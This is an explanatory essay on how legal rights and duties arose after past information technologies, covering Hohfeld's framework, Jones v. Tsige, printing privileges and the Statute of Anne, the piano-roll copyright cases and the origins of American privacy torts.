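# How new legal rights and duties emerged after past information technologies, and which AI responsibilities have no owner

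## What counts as a new legal right or duty, and how is its arrival dated?

*Testimony of Cyril F. Evans*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, records that Evans, the only radio operator on the British steamer *Californian*, went to bed at half past eleven on the night of 14 April 1912. The *Titanic* began sending distress calls shortly afterwards. Nobody on the *Californian* heard them, though it was closer than the liner that eventually reached the scene. No law required Evans to stay up. Three months later, the U.S. Congress (1912) required many ships leaving American ports to keep an operator on duty at all times.

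New legal rights and duties have often followed new ways of copying, recording, storing and finding information. Authors' copyright came after the printing press, a right to privacy after the snapshot camera and the popular newspaper, data protection after the computer database, and a European right to have links removed from search results after the search engine. Some of these rights took decades to arrive, and countries with the same technology often made different laws. Artificial intelligence has reopened the subject because people expect someone to answer for what AI systems do, and the law does not always make clear who. Any comparison of these cases depends on what counts as a right, when it counts as new, and how it is dated.

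### Rights and their counterparts

Lawyers use the word "right" loosely. The standard way to make it precise is a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld set out in the 1910s. Hohfeld noticed that the word covers four different legal positions, each with a corresponding position held by someone else. Scholars disagree about the details, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they widely accept the scheme itself.

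For most purposes the important pair is the claim and the duty. The legal philosopher Kramer illustrates it with a debt in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*. John has a claim to £100 from Mary if, and only if, Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100, so the claim and the duty are the same legal fact, described from John's side or from Mary's.

A liberty is weaker than a claim. A tourist is at liberty to photograph a busy street if nobody has a claim against her doing so. Hohfeld called the passers-by's position a "no-right", meaning that she does them no legal wrong by taking the picture, even if they dislike it.

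A power is the ability to change somebody's legal position. Someone who receives a letter offering a house for sale can bind the seller to a contract by posting an acceptance. Until the offer lapses, the seller can be bound in this way. Hohfeld called the seller's position a "liability", though in ordinary legal English the word usually means having to answer for harm.

An immunity is freedom from having one's legal position changed by someone else. If a man signs a contract to sell his neighbour's car, the neighbour still owns it, because the man has no legal power to transfer it (Hohfeld called this lack of power a "disability"). Internet lawyers use "immunity" more narrowly to mean protection from liability, such as a website's protection from suits over its users' posts. A person defamed by a post would normally have the power to sue the publisher and obtain a judgment for money, but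 the immunity removes that power against the website. This is new law that benefits the website at the defamed person's expense, but it is easy to leave out of a history of rights because it gives nobody a new duty.

In the strict sense, a right is a claim that a person can enforce, and a duty is the matching obligation on someone else. These definitions are useful mainly as a check, since people tend to announce rights without saying who owes what. The philosophers Parker and Danks, in *How Technological Advances Can Reveal Rights*, list three recent examples: a right to be forgotten, a right to disconnect from work messages after hours, and a right to public anonymity. They complain that such proposals rarely make the right's source or scope very clear. "A right to be forgotten" has almost no content until someone specifies who must delete what, and when.

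### How courts and legislatures make them

A legislature makes new rights and duties by statute. It can act whenever it has the votes, choose the date a rule takes effect, and add licences, inspectors and fines. In common-law countries, including England and most of Canada and the United States, judges also make law, case by case. A judge has to wait for someone to sue, and then rules on events that have already happened. An appeal court's ruling binds the courts below it. Much of this judge-made law consists of torts, which are civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue for compensation or for an order to stop.

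The Court of Appeal for Ontario's decision in *Jones v. Tsige* (2012) is a good example of a court creating a new legal right. Winnie Tsige and Sandra Jones worked at different branches of the Bank of Montreal and did not know each other, but Tsige was in a relationship with Jones's former husband. Over about four years, Tsige opened Jones's account records at least 174 times. She published nothing and kept no copies. The bank suspended her for a week without pay and withheld a bonus. Jones sued, but the first judge dismissed the case because he read the precedents as showing that Ontario had no tort of invasion of privacy.

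Three appeal judges disagreed with the lower court and recognised a tort called intrusion upon seclusion. The claimant must show that the defendant invaded her private affairs intentionally or recklessly and without lawful justification, and that a reasonable person would find the invasion highly offensive and distressing. She need not have lost money. The judges set a range of up to $20,000 for ordinary awards and gave Jones $10,000.

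Tsige had argued that Canada's privacy statutes already reflected careful economic and policy choices, and that any extension of them should be left to Parliament and the provincial legislature. Justice Sharpe, writing for the court, replied that the federal statute on personal information governs organisations, so Jones could have complained only about the bank, her own employer. The bank might have had a complete answer, because Tsige was a rogue employee acting against its policy. Sharpe added that a complaint could not lead to damages. This seems mistaken, since the statute allows a complainant to go on to the Federal Court, which can award them, but his other reasons don't depend on it. He was also not persuaded that legislatures had special competence here. Four provinces had enacted privacy torts, but none had defined an invasion of privacy precisely, so their judges faced much the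 same work as Ontario's.

The argument depended on how regulation differs from tort. Under a regulatory statute, a public body supervises conduct, often before anyone is harmed, and any fine normally goes to the state. A tort depends on an injured person suing afterwards, although the prospect of paying damages may make people careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the law-and-economics scholar Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between them. Liability works well where private parties understand a risk better than officials do, and it is cheaper to run because nobody goes to court until something has gone wrong. Regulation works well where the person responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued. Jones happened to become suspicious, but most victims of secret database snooping will never find out, so such snooping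 is a rather poor candidate for a tort by these criteria.

### A new right, or an old one meeting a new device?

It is hard to say whether the Ontario judges created a right or found one. Sharpe's account had elements of both. He wrote that technology posed "a novel threat to a right of privacy" that the common law had protected for hundreds of years "under various guises". He had some grounds for this, because actions for breach of confidence, defamation, nuisance and breach of copyright had all protected parts of private life. But none of them clearly applied when a stranger read a woman's bank records and told nobody.

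Parker and Danks argue that such rights exist before the machines that make them matter. On their account, a right rests on an interest, meaning some part of a person's well-being that is important enough to justify holding another party to a duty. That party must be some kind of agent, so the people of Pompeii could not hold Vesuvius to a duty, even though its eruption was ruinous for them. Suppose people have an interest in strangers not teleporting into their homes. On this account, the right against it already exists, and it imposes no duty only because nobody can teleport. If somebody built a teleporter, the duty would appear. Parker and Danks call this kind of right "revealed".

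They explain this by comparing how much an interest matters morally with how much practical power its holder has to advance it. The resources needed to act on an interest used to keep the two roughly proportionate. Before satellite tracking, police needed so many officers to follow a suspect for weeks that doing so was evidence of a serious reason. A cheap tracker removes that evidence. Police can then let a slight interest override the suspect's weightier one, so the suspect needs a legal duty that was previously unnecessary.

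This account risks recognizing too many rights, since any interest that a new device upset would turn out to have been a right all along. Parker and Danks answer that interests still have to be weighed against each other. *Star Wars* fans may have an interest in George Lucas leaving the original films alone, but his interests in his own work outweigh theirs. This answer needs a theory of which interests weigh more, and they acknowledge that they don't supply one. They also concede that a technology could occasionally create an entirely new interest, in which case the right would be new in every sense. The philosophical dispute therefore remains open, and facts of legal history seem unlikely to settle it.

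Judges were still divided in 2026 over a more practical version of the same dispute. On 15 May, the Supreme Court of Canada created a tort of intimate partner violence in *Ahluwalia v. Ahluwalia*, summarised in the Court's *Case in Brief* (2026). The case was not about technology, but its test applies to any new tort. A court must first find wrongful conduct against an interest that private law recognises, or one with "emerging acceptance", a phrase from the judgment quoted in LIANS's *New tort of intimate partner violence*. It must also find the existing torts inadequate. Only then may it shape a new one, within the purposes of tort law and the proper role of judges.

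According to *A supreme recipe for new torts* (2026), by the law firm Torys, every judge endorsed the approach in *Jones*, but they split six to three on the result. The majority considered existing torts inadequate if they mischaracterise the wrong. In its view, assault covers the separate blows and threats but not one partner's coercive control of the other. Justice Jamal, for the three dissenters, saw no gap to fill where existing torts could compensate the plaintiff in full. They could here, since the husband had conceded liability under them and the award was $100,000 on either view.

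Jamal's position suggests that historians can treat a right as new when a claimant can win on facts that would previously have meant losing. *Jones* clearly meets this test, because a judge had just dismissed the claim. *Ahluwalia* is less simple, because Ms Ahluwalia would have won anyway, and the right is new only for a later claimant who can prove coercive control but no assault. The test should therefore consider every case the law newly covers, which may be a wider range than the case that changed it. It leaves aside whether a moral right already existed.

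### Four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare one technology with another.

- **Public availability** is when the general public could first buy or use the technology.
- **First articulate claim** is the first public statement of the right or duty in terms that a court or legislature could adopt.
- **First binding recognition** is the first statute or appellate judgment that makes it enforceable in a given country.
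- **General coverage** is when the rule reaches most of the people or organisations in that country whose conduct it concerns.

The recognition lag is the number of years from public availability to first binding recognition.

All four dates are harder to fix than they sound. Ship's radio was never a consumer product. Chamberlain (1912) reported in the *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* that shipowners usually paid a wireless company a rental that covered both the apparatus and the operator's wages. The lag for the radio watch therefore has to be measured from another point, such as the first commercial use at sea, and anyone who calculates it has to state which. The date of the first claim is the least certain of the four, because an earlier pamphlet or speech can always turn up.

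Recognition also needs a dating rule, and the sensible date to use is enactment. A bill to require two radio operators on ships reached the Senate on 14 December 1911, and the resulting Act was approved on 23 July 1912. Its wider rules took effect for passenger ships in October 1912, for the Great Lakes in April 1913, and for ocean cargo steamers in July 1913. The Senate date is too early because a bill can still fail, and the later dates only phase in a duty that the legislature has already settled. If a law takes effect in a later year than its enactment, both years should be recorded. The later dates are relevant to general coverage, which was never complete in this case because the Act exempted ships on routes of less than 200 miles.

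Trial judgments do not count as binding recognition. Before *Jones*, several Ontario judges had refused to strike out privacy claims at an early stage, but this left open whether the province recognised a privacy tort. Dates can also differ within a federation. Saskatchewan had enacted a privacy tort by 1978, while Ontario did not have a privacy tort until 2012, so a single date for "Canada" would hide a gap of at least 34 years.

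### When a responsibility has an owner

A responsibility has no owner when people think someone should perform a task, or answer for it, but no law clearly assigns it to an identifiable person or body. A responsibility counts as assigned if it has a named duty-holder, a stated event that triggers the duty, and someone who can enforce it.

The parts of the test follow from Hohfeld's pairs. A duty is always somebody's duty. Without a stated event, such as a ship leaving port, nobody can say on which day the duty-holder broke it. Enforcement is a power, and some regulator, prosecutor or injured person has to hold it. The test is stricter about enforcement than Kramer's account, which allows that a legal duty may exist and be wholly unenforceable. Kramer may be right about the concept, but the test counts such a duty as unowned because a person who depends on the task gets very little from it.

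The two cases above show how the answers can change. The American Act of 1910 required larger passenger ships to carry one skilled operator, but Chamberlain observed that a single operator had to sleep some of the time.

| Task | Who owes the duty | What sets it off | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for distress calls while the sole operator sleeps, US Act of 1910 | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
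| The same task, US Act of 1912 | The ship's master | Navigating the vessel | The federal government, by a $100 penalty |
| Keeping out of a stranger's bank records, Ontario before 2012 | The bank, under federal statute | Misuse of records in its care | A regulator, after a complaint |
| The same task, Ontario after *Jones v. Tsige* | Whoever looks | An intentional, highly offensive intrusion without lawful justification | The account holder, by suing |

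In the third row, all three parts have an answer, yet the person who snooped owed her victim nothing that a court would enforce. A responsibility's owner can be the wrong one from the injured person's point of view, so it matters to describe the task narrowly before applying the test.

Giving a duty an owner also does not ensure that it is performed. The U.S. Congress penalised a ship's master only for wilfully failing to keep the radio watch. Inspectors examined the radio apparatus in port, shortly before departure, so they could not tell who would be awake at sea.

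## How did printing and mechanical music change the law of copying?

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, by about 1450. The press reached England a generation later, and the British Parliament passed the first copyright statute in 1710, roughly 260 years after Gutenberg's invention. For much of that time, printers had exclusive rights from city governments, monarchs and their own guild, but authors rarely had any.

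### Privileges in Venice

The earliest known exclusive right to print dates from 1469, when the government of Venice gave Johannes of Speyer, an immigrant from Mainz, a monopoly on all printing in the city and its territories for five years. *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* (Kostylo, 2008) compares this to a modern patent, since Venice had long made such grants to foreigners who brought new skills. Johannes died within months, and a marginal note in the official register records the right as void. The government did not renew it for his brother.

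For the next two decades or so, Venetian printers mostly competed without protection, and they printed too much. By 1473 people were already complaining that the city was flooded with books. A printer had to spend heavily before selling anything. Paper and labour for 930 copies of a Bible in 1478 would have cost about 450 to 500 ducats, when a typesetter might earn 50 or 60 a year. Rival editions of the same text then pushed the price down. Printers began asking for exclusive rights to particular titles, and by 1526 the government had granted at least 254 of these "privileges". Most applicants were printers, but others also received privileges. Daniele Barbaro, for example, was given ten years' protection in 1493 for a book by his late brother.

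Kostylo concludes that the market in books, more than the press itself, gave rise to the idea of owning a text. The timing supports her, because the demand for privileges followed the glut of books rather than the first presses. But the press made the glut possible, so the two causes are hard to separate. In 1545, Venice passed its first law dealing with authorship, 165 years before Britain's statute. Kostylo's *Commentary on the Venetian Decree of 1545 regulating author/printer relations* (2008) covers that law.

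### The Stationers' Company

In England the right to print a book belonged to members of the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade. Queen Mary granted the Company a charter in 1557, and from then on only its members and people with a licence from the Crown could print. Once a member had obtained permission from the Company's wardens and entered a book in the register, no other member could print it, and the Company's court could fine anyone who did. According to the legal historian Ronan Deazley's *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008), the right was perpetual, and its owner could sell it or leave it in a will. Authors could not hold it because they were not members.

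Historians disagree about why Mary granted the charter. The preamble contains a complaint about seditious and heretical books, from which some historians conclude that the stationers got a monopoly in return for policing the press. Deazley is sceptical. The guild had been asking for a charter since at least 1542, and Mary's Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed it with the wording about Catholic doctrine still in place. Only about fifty of the register's 1,600 entries from the first fourteen years record official licences, which suggests that the guild was acting more as a trade body than as a censor.

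In the Licensing Act of 1662, Parliament linked censorship and property more closely by requiring official approval before publication and protecting the owners of registered books against reprinting. Publishers therefore had a statutory right in England by 1662 at the latest, before authors gained theirs in 1710.

### Why 1710?

The Licensing Act was temporary, and in the 1690s Parliament had to decide whether to renew it. The philosopher John Locke opposed renewal. He complained to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of the House of Commons, that the stationers had a monopoly over the ancient Latin authors, printed them badly and charged too much. Locke thought it might be reasonable to give someone who bought a work from its author a right lasting 50 or 70 years from the author's death or the first printing, but he thought a perpetual right was unreasonable and harmful to learning.

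The Commons refused to renew the Act, and it expired in May 1695. Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008) shows that the reasons Clarke carried to the House of Lords closely resembled Locke's. They concerned restraint of trade and the Company's abuses much more than freedom of speech. The stationers lost their statutory protection largely because Parliament disliked how they had used it.

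Clarke's replacement bill regulated printing but did not protect property in books. The stationers petitioned against it, saying they would be "utterly ruined", and it died in committee. About a dozen bills to regulate the press came before Parliament over ten years, and the only one to pass targeted blasphemy. The booksellers failed to win protection for their property as long as they tied it to censorship.

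Daniel Defoe, later the author of *Robinson Crusoe*, gave the booksellers a better argument. In a 1704 essay he opposed licensing but called for a law against printers who reproduced other people's books. He returned to the subject repeatedly in his journal, describing an author who studies for seven years to finish a work and a "pirate" who reprints it at a quarter of the price. Deazley's *Commentary on Defoe's Essay on the Regulation of the Press 1704* (2008) traces how the booksellers adopted this argument. Thirteen of them told the Commons in 1707 that piracy discouraged learned men from writing. Another group made the same complaint on 12 December 1709, and this time the Commons allowed a bill.

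The lapse of licensing explains the date much better than the press does. Printers in 1710 were using much the same kind of press as their grandfathers, but the legal position of the booksellers, who were the petitioners, had changed. The lapse can't be the whole explanation, because Parliament didn't act for another fifteen years. The booksellers' change of argument after 1704 helps explain the delay, though Deazley admits that Defoe's effect on Parliament is partly conjecture.

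### What Parliament gave them

The booksellers' bill to Parliament described books as the "undoubted property" of their authors, or of whoever had bought the rights from them, and set no time limit. Parliament passed a version with time limits on 5 April 1710. *The Statute of Anne* (1710) gave the owner of a book already in print the sole right to print it for 21 years. For a new book, the term was 14 years from first publication. The Lords added that the right would then return to the author, if still living, for another 14 years.

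The right covered printing, reprinting and importing the book. The author or anyone who bought the right from the author could hold it, whether or not they belonged to the Stationers' Company. Owners had to register the book and supply nine copies to libraries, and they had three months after an offence to sue. Parliament also provided a way to challenge excessive prices.

Deazley argues in *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008) that the statute's main purpose was to keep useful books coming by offering writers and publishers a limited right. He disagrees with historians who regard it as a victory for the London booksellers, and with those who see it as mainly an attack on their monopoly. The amendments support him. The Lords returned the second 14 years of protection to the author, when they could have set a single 28-year term that a bookseller would probably have owned in full.

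The Act was poorly drafted. One clause was meant to help people whose books the Company's clerk refused to register, but its literal wording protected the clerk instead. More seriously, Parliament never defined "property" or "copies", and the booksellers later made use of this.

### The end of perpetual copyright

Protection ran out for old books in 1731 and for later books after that. The London booksellers argued that authors already had a perpetual right at common law, which they had sold to the booksellers, and that the statute had only added to it. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench agreed, in a dispute over *The Seasons*, a long poem by James Thomson. Lord Mansfield thought it just that an author should profit from his own labour, but Thomson had died in 1748 and a bookseller was now profiting from the poem.

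Alexander Donaldson, a Scottish bookseller, was soon sued over the same poem. A court permanently barred him from printing it, and he appealed to the House of Lords. Eleven judges advised the Lords. By the count in Deazley's *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* (2008), seven accepted that a common-law copyright existed, six of whom thought it had survived the statute. The Lords could ignore this advice, though they seldom did. Four of the five peers who spoke opposed the booksellers suing Donaldson. Lord Camden warned that learning would be "locked up in the hands of the Tonsons and the Lintots", two leading bookselling families, and that they would charge whatever they liked.

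In February 1774 the House of Lords lifted the order against Donaldson. Copyright in a published book now lasted only as long as the statute allowed. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the Lords found that the common-law right had never existed, or that Parliament had abolished it in 1710. The confusion began partly because contemporary reports misrecorded one judge's opinion. Deazley makes a good case that the Lords found the right had never existed, since the peers who carried the vote mostly denied it, but other historians disagree. The losing booksellers petitioned for a new statute within a week. Their bill passed the Commons but stalled in the Lords.

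### Music that nobody could read

American law on mechanical music seems to have moved much faster. A player piano works from a roll of perforated paper that passes over a row of air ducts. Each hole lets air into one duct, which makes the piano sound the matching note. By 1902 Americans owned 70,000 to 75,000 such instruments, and manufacturers were making at least a million rolls a year. The manufacturers did not have to pay composers.

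The White-Smith Music Publishing Company, which owned the copyright in the songs "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", sued the Apollo Company for selling piano rolls that played them. Federal law gave White-Smith the sole right to copy its music, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether a roll was a copy. On 24 February 1908 it held that a roll was not. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, Justice Day (1908) adopted a definition of a musical copy as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". He treated a roll as part of a machine because the evidence showed that even people who made rolls could not read them as music. He added that a wider definition would have made ordinary music boxes infringe copyright, although they were familiar when Congress wrote the law. Day accepted that manufacturers were using music without paying for it, but he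 thought this was a matter for Congress.

Justice Holmes accepted the result because of the earlier decisions, but he thought anything that mechanically reproduced a composer's arrangement of sounds should in principle count as a copy. If the statute was too narrow for that, he believed Congress should generally change it.

Congress did so on 4 March 1909, barely a year later. But composers had waited at least 21 years, since a federal court ruled against a copyright owner over perforated music in 1888. Bills to help them had been before Congress since 1906, and the committees had put them off until the Supreme Court ruled, so the ruling triggered a law that was already largely under way.

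### The two-cent licence

The Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, backed White-Smith's suit. The House Committee on Patents found in *The House Report on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909) that Aeolian had signed contracts with more than 80 music publishers. Each publisher gave Aeolian the exclusive right to make rolls of all its music, present and future, for at least 35 years. In return, Aeolian promised to have a suit brought and taken to the Supreme Court. If White-Smith had won, Aeolian's competitors would have been barred from making rolls of much of the country's popular music.

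The danger of a monopoly remained after the court loss, because further contracts anticipated that Congress would create the right. The committee had first meant to give copyright owners full control, but the hearings persuaded it that this would probably produce a "mechanical-music trust". It also thought composers might suffer if they had only one customer. Aeolian's rivals proposed a solution through their lawyer, who told Congress in 1906 that they did not object to paying composers, as long as every manufacturer who paid could use the music.

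The result was a compulsory licence, a permission that a rights owner cannot refuse to anyone who pays a set price. In the *1909 Copyright Act*, the U.S. Congress applied it to newly published music as follows.

1. The copyright owner could at first forbid everyone to put the music on rolls or records.
2. If the owner recorded it, or permitted or knowingly tolerated a recording, any other manufacturer could make similar use of it.
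3. Each manufacturer then owed the owner two cents for every roll or record it made. The owner could demand a monthly report, under oath, of how many that was.
4. Payment freed the roll or record from further copyright claims, except over public performance for profit.

Once Aeolian had issued a roll of a song, a competitor could make 10,000 rolls of the same song by paying the copyright owner $200, even if the composer objected. In Hohfeld's terms, the owner's claim that others not record the music became a claim to be paid when they did.

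The two-cent price was a compromise. Several bills had proposed a percentage, and record makers complained that two cents was too much on a cheap record. The law professor Harry Henn's study in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) put the fee at about five per cent of the manufacturer's price at the time. Some people doubted that Congress could force an owner to license at all. The House committee answered that Congress was creating a new right rather than taking away an old one, so it could attach whatever conditions it thought wise. Parliament had in effect done the same in 1710, when it gave booksellers a shorter right than they wanted.

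Other countries had the same machines and treated them differently. The House committee described their law shortly before the American statute passed.

| Country | Position on mechanical music by early 1909 |
|---|---|
| Austria | An 1895 statute allowed it freely |
| Germany | A 1901 statute allowed it, unless the machine could imitate a performer's own expression |
| Britain | A 1906 statute said that perforated rolls were not pirated copies |
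| France | Courts allowed recordings of the music but not of a song's words |
| Italy | A court required the composer's consent, with an appeal pending |

Most of these governments had left manufacturers free to reproduce music mechanically, which counts against the claim that new media provoke overreaction. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, had exempted mechanical instruments in 1886, but in 1908 its members agreed at Berlin that composers should control mechanical recordings of their music. Each country could set its own limits on this right. The United States was not a member. Congress gave the new right to foreign composers only if their own country granted Americans a similar one, and in early 1909 few of the countries in the table did.

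## How did snapshot cameras and the popular press lead to a right to privacy?

Copyright gave most people no control over pictures of themselves, which became much easier to take in the late 1880s. George Eastman's company had its first Kodak camera on general sale in the United States by July 1888, according to the George Eastman Museum's *Kodak camera (barrel shutter)*. It cost $25, or about $625 in 2017 money, and came loaded with film for 100 pictures. The owner pulled a string, pressed a button and turned a key to wind on the film. After the hundredth picture, the owner sent the camera back to the company, which developed the film for $10 and returned the camera with a new roll. In 1900 the company introduced the Brownie, a cardboard camera that cost one dollar, and aimed much of its advertising at children. Customers bought 100,000 in the first year, according to the Franklin Institute's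 *Kodak Brownie Camera*.

In 1880 the editor E. L. Godkin complained that part of the American press had taken to exploring people's private lives, which was especially painful for the bereaved. He warned that individuals were losing "the right of privacy". *The Right to Privacy's Place in the Intellectual History of Tort Law* (Leebron, 1991) suggests that this may have been one of the first American uses of the phrase. Godkin returned to the subject in a July 1890 magazine article, but he expected little from the law. The only remedy he could see was social disgrace for newspapermen who invaded privacy, and he doubted that this would work while making money brought so much prestige.

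### An argument from unpublished letters

Five months later, the Boston law partners Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued in *The Right to Privacy* that American judges could award damages for invasions of privacy without new legislation. They complained about "instantaneous photographs" and the press, and thought gossip harmed its readers as well as its victims because it crowded out more serious matters.

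Libel law could not protect privacy because it compensated people only for damage to their reputation. If publicity distressed a woman but her neighbours thought no worse of her, she had no claim. Warren and Brandeis therefore started their argument from the law on unpublished writings.

Authors could stop anyone from publishing their private letters or diaries, regardless of literary merit. This right was separate from statutory copyright, which let authors profit from work they chose to publish. Judges usually said that it protected property. Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed, and their best example was a man whose diary mentions that he and his wife dined apart one evening. Nobody who got hold of the diary could lawfully print the page or reveal the fact. Copyright covers wording, not facts, so they argued that the law must be protecting the man's domestic life. They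 also had a precedent from 1849, when an English court stopped a man from exhibiting etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own amusement, and from publishing a catalogue that only described them.

Some judges had instead based their rulings on broken promises. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), a photographer had sold a customer's portrait to a stationer for use on Christmas cards. The English judge held that the photographer, by taking her order, had implicitly promised to make prints only for her. During the argument he asked what would happen if a photographer took someone's picture "on the sly", and her lawyer admitted that there would be no contract to rely on.

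Warren and Brandeis drew their main point about technology from this exchange. As long as a portrait required a sitting, a careful person could rely on contract, because the photographer had to deal with her first. Once a stranger could take her picture without her knowledge, she needed a right that held against everybody. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the old cases had protected an "inviolate personality" all along, and that judges only had to apply the same principle to people's faces, sayings and private acts.

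The argument, though clever, attributes to earlier judges a principle that few of them had stated. Leebron finds that every earlier case protecting privacy rested on a property right, either an established one or one the judges had just identified. Warren and Brandeis also overlooked a case that would have helped them. In 1881 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld an award to a woman whose doctor had brought a friend to watch her give birth, and the judges said she had a legal right to privacy in her own apartment at such a time. The published report does not make clear which tort they were applying.

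Warren and Brandeis proposed limits on the right. They excluded matters of public interest, statements that libel law already protected (such as those made in court), and facts that the person concerned had published or agreed to have published. Under their proposal, a newspaper could report that a candidate for Congress had a speech impediment, but not that a private man had one. They thought the right should probably not cover spoken gossip unless it caused some specific loss. A publisher could not escape liability by proving that the story was true or that he had meant no harm. They proposed damages as the normal remedy, with court orders against publication in only a few cases.

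### An actress and a flour advertisement

Newspapers had already reported one case when Warren and Brandeis wrote "The Right to Privacy." In June 1890 the actress Marion Manola was performing in New York in a role that required her to wear tights. Her company's manager, who wanted a picture for advertising, and a photographer took a flash photograph of her from one of the boxes. Manola obtained a temporary order against its use. *Manola v. Stevens* settled very little, because nobody came to court to oppose making the order permanent and so no judge heard the other side.

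A later New York case had a less sympathetic claim. *Schuyler against Curtis and the Right to Privacy* describes how relatives of the late Mary Hamilton Schuyler sued to stop a women's association from exhibiting a statue of her at the World's Fair. They won at first, but the state's highest court ruled against them in 1895, holding that any right of privacy she had ended when she died.

Abigail Roberson, a minor, sued through a guardian. She complained that a milling company had put her portrait on about 25,000 advertisements without her consent, under the words "Flour of the Family", and displayed them in shops, warehouses and saloons. She said that people who recognised her jeered, and that she became ill and took to her bed. She wanted $15,000 and an order to stop the advertisements. The defendants replied that the law gave her no claim even if all this was true.

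Two lower courts sided with her, but the New York Court of Appeals reversed them 4–3 in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902). Chief Judge Parker had read Warren and Brandeis with some respect, but he found that each of the English cases rested on property or a breach of trust. He worried more about where the right would stop. If Roberson could object to her picture on an advertisement, someone else could object to a picture in a newspaper, and then to a written description, a spoken comment or an insult. A legislature could ban unauthorised portraits in advertising and go no further, but a court had to decide on principle, and Parker thought the principle would cover all of these.

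Libel law did not help Roberson either. Parker accepted that an advertisement, especially one for certain medicines, could be libellous if it held a person up to ridicule, but Roberson had not pleaded libel and complained instead that the portrait was a good likeness.

In his dissent, Judge Gray treated instantaneous photography as an aggression that people would have to put up with, but he objected to strangers using the pictures for profit. If Roberson's face helped to sell flour, he argued, its value belonged to her, much as an unpublished letter belonged to its writer. This answers most of Parker's worry, since a rule about commercial use does not cover gossip or insults. However, Gray based his argument on property, the idea that Warren and Brandeis had tried to leave behind.

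The decision caused public outrage, according to Wikipedia's *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (2020), and in 1903 the New York legislature passed a law, as Parker had said it could. The statute made it a minor crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it allowed that person to sue. The magazine *New York Archives*, quoted in *Right to privacy* (Randall, 2023), calls it the earliest statute of its kind in the country. It is still in force, but it did little about newspaper gossip, Warren and Brandeis's main complaint. New York's judges continued to read *Roberson* as denying any wider right, as one did in *Riddle v. MacFadden* in 1911.

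### Georgia goes further

Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite result on similar facts. An Atlanta photographer gave an insurance agent a negative of the artist Paolo Pavesich. The picture then ran in an *Atlanta Constitution* advertisement, which presented Pavesich as a healthy man who had bought life insurance, next to a sickly man who had not. The text under his picture had him praising policies he had never owned. He sued for $25,000, and a trial judge dismissed the case.

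The Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously revived the idea of a right to privacy in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). Justice Cobb conceded that no court before 1890 had based a decision on such a right. He said judges had to leave a case to the legislature if it was new in principle, but had a duty to decide it if only its facts were new. He placed Pavesich's case in the second group because he derived privacy from natural law, the idea that people have some rights whether or not a government grants them. He supported this with older rules against eavesdropping and disturbing noise, and argued that if people are at liberty to show themselves in public, they must also be at liberty to withdraw.

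Cobb responded to Parker's fear of endless litigation by limiting the right. Privacy could not override freedom of speech or of the press, though he did not think an insurance advertisement exercised either. People could waive the right, but the waiver covered only the purpose they had agreed to. Anyone who held or sought public office gave up much of the right.

Cobb also compared the man in the advertisement to a slave with a merciless master. In *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*, Allen (2012) accepts that many readers would call the comparison hyperbole and natural law a myth. She defends the decision anyway, partly because Cobb's arguments from existing law were strong enough without either. Other critics have objected that the privacy tort conflicts with free speech or merely duplicates older torts.

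The second complaint has some force in Pavesich's own case. The court held that he also had a good claim for libel, since acquaintances who knew he had no policy would take him for a liar. Abigail Roberson was in a different position, because the flour advertisement attributed no false statement to her. The right was new for people like her, who in Georgia after 1905 could win without proving libel.

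### Four torts and a right to sell

Allen identifies Georgia's top court as the first in any state to recognise privacy as a tort in its own right. Many others followed, and by 1960 there were more than 300 American cases. William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts, sorted them that year into four separate wrongs:

- intruding on a person's seclusion or private affairs
- publicising embarrassing private facts
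- giving publicity that shows a person in a false light
- using a person's name or likeness for one's own advantage

In Prosser's scheme, Roberson's complaint belongs under appropriation of name or likeness, and a truthful gossip column belongs under public disclosure of private facts. Ontario's judges adopted the tort of intrusion upon seclusion in *Jones v. Tsige*, more than fifty years after Prosser's article.

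Prosser thought the four torts had little in common beyond the name. The legal scholar Edward Bloustein replied in 1964 that all of them were injuries to human dignity. The dispute matters when somebody invades privacy in an unfamiliar way. Prosser's account requires the victim to fit the facts into one of the four torts, while Bloustein's allows a judge to extend the general principle, as Cobb did.

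Celebrities had a different problem, since many were happy to appear in advertisements for pay. Haelan Laboratories, a chewing-gum company, had bought the exclusive right to use baseball players' photographs, and its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that New York law protected only a player's feelings. On that view, a player who took Haelan's money had merely promised not to sue Haelan, and Haelan had no right it could enforce against anyone else.

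A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1953, holding that a player also had a "right of publicity", which he could grant exclusively to one company. In Hohfeld's terms, the player now had a power to give Haelan its own claim against Topps. The federal court was interpreting New York law, and the state's highest court later disagreed, holding that the 1903 statute was the only source of such a right there. But many other states adopted the right, and some legislatures have since extended it to likenesses made with AI.

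### The same cameras in Europe

European countries had much the same photographic equipment but recognised rights over photographs at very different times.

| Place | First binding recognition | What the right covered | Years from the Kodak's American launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Appeal court, 1867 | Withdrawing consent to the sale of a photograph | 21 before |
| New York | Statute, 1903 | Names and pictures in advertising and trade | 15 after |
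| Georgia | Highest court, 1905 | Private life in general, subject to free speech | 17 after |
| Germany | Statute, 1907 | Publishing a person's likeness | 19 after |
| England | Highest court, 2004 | Misuse of private information | 116 after |

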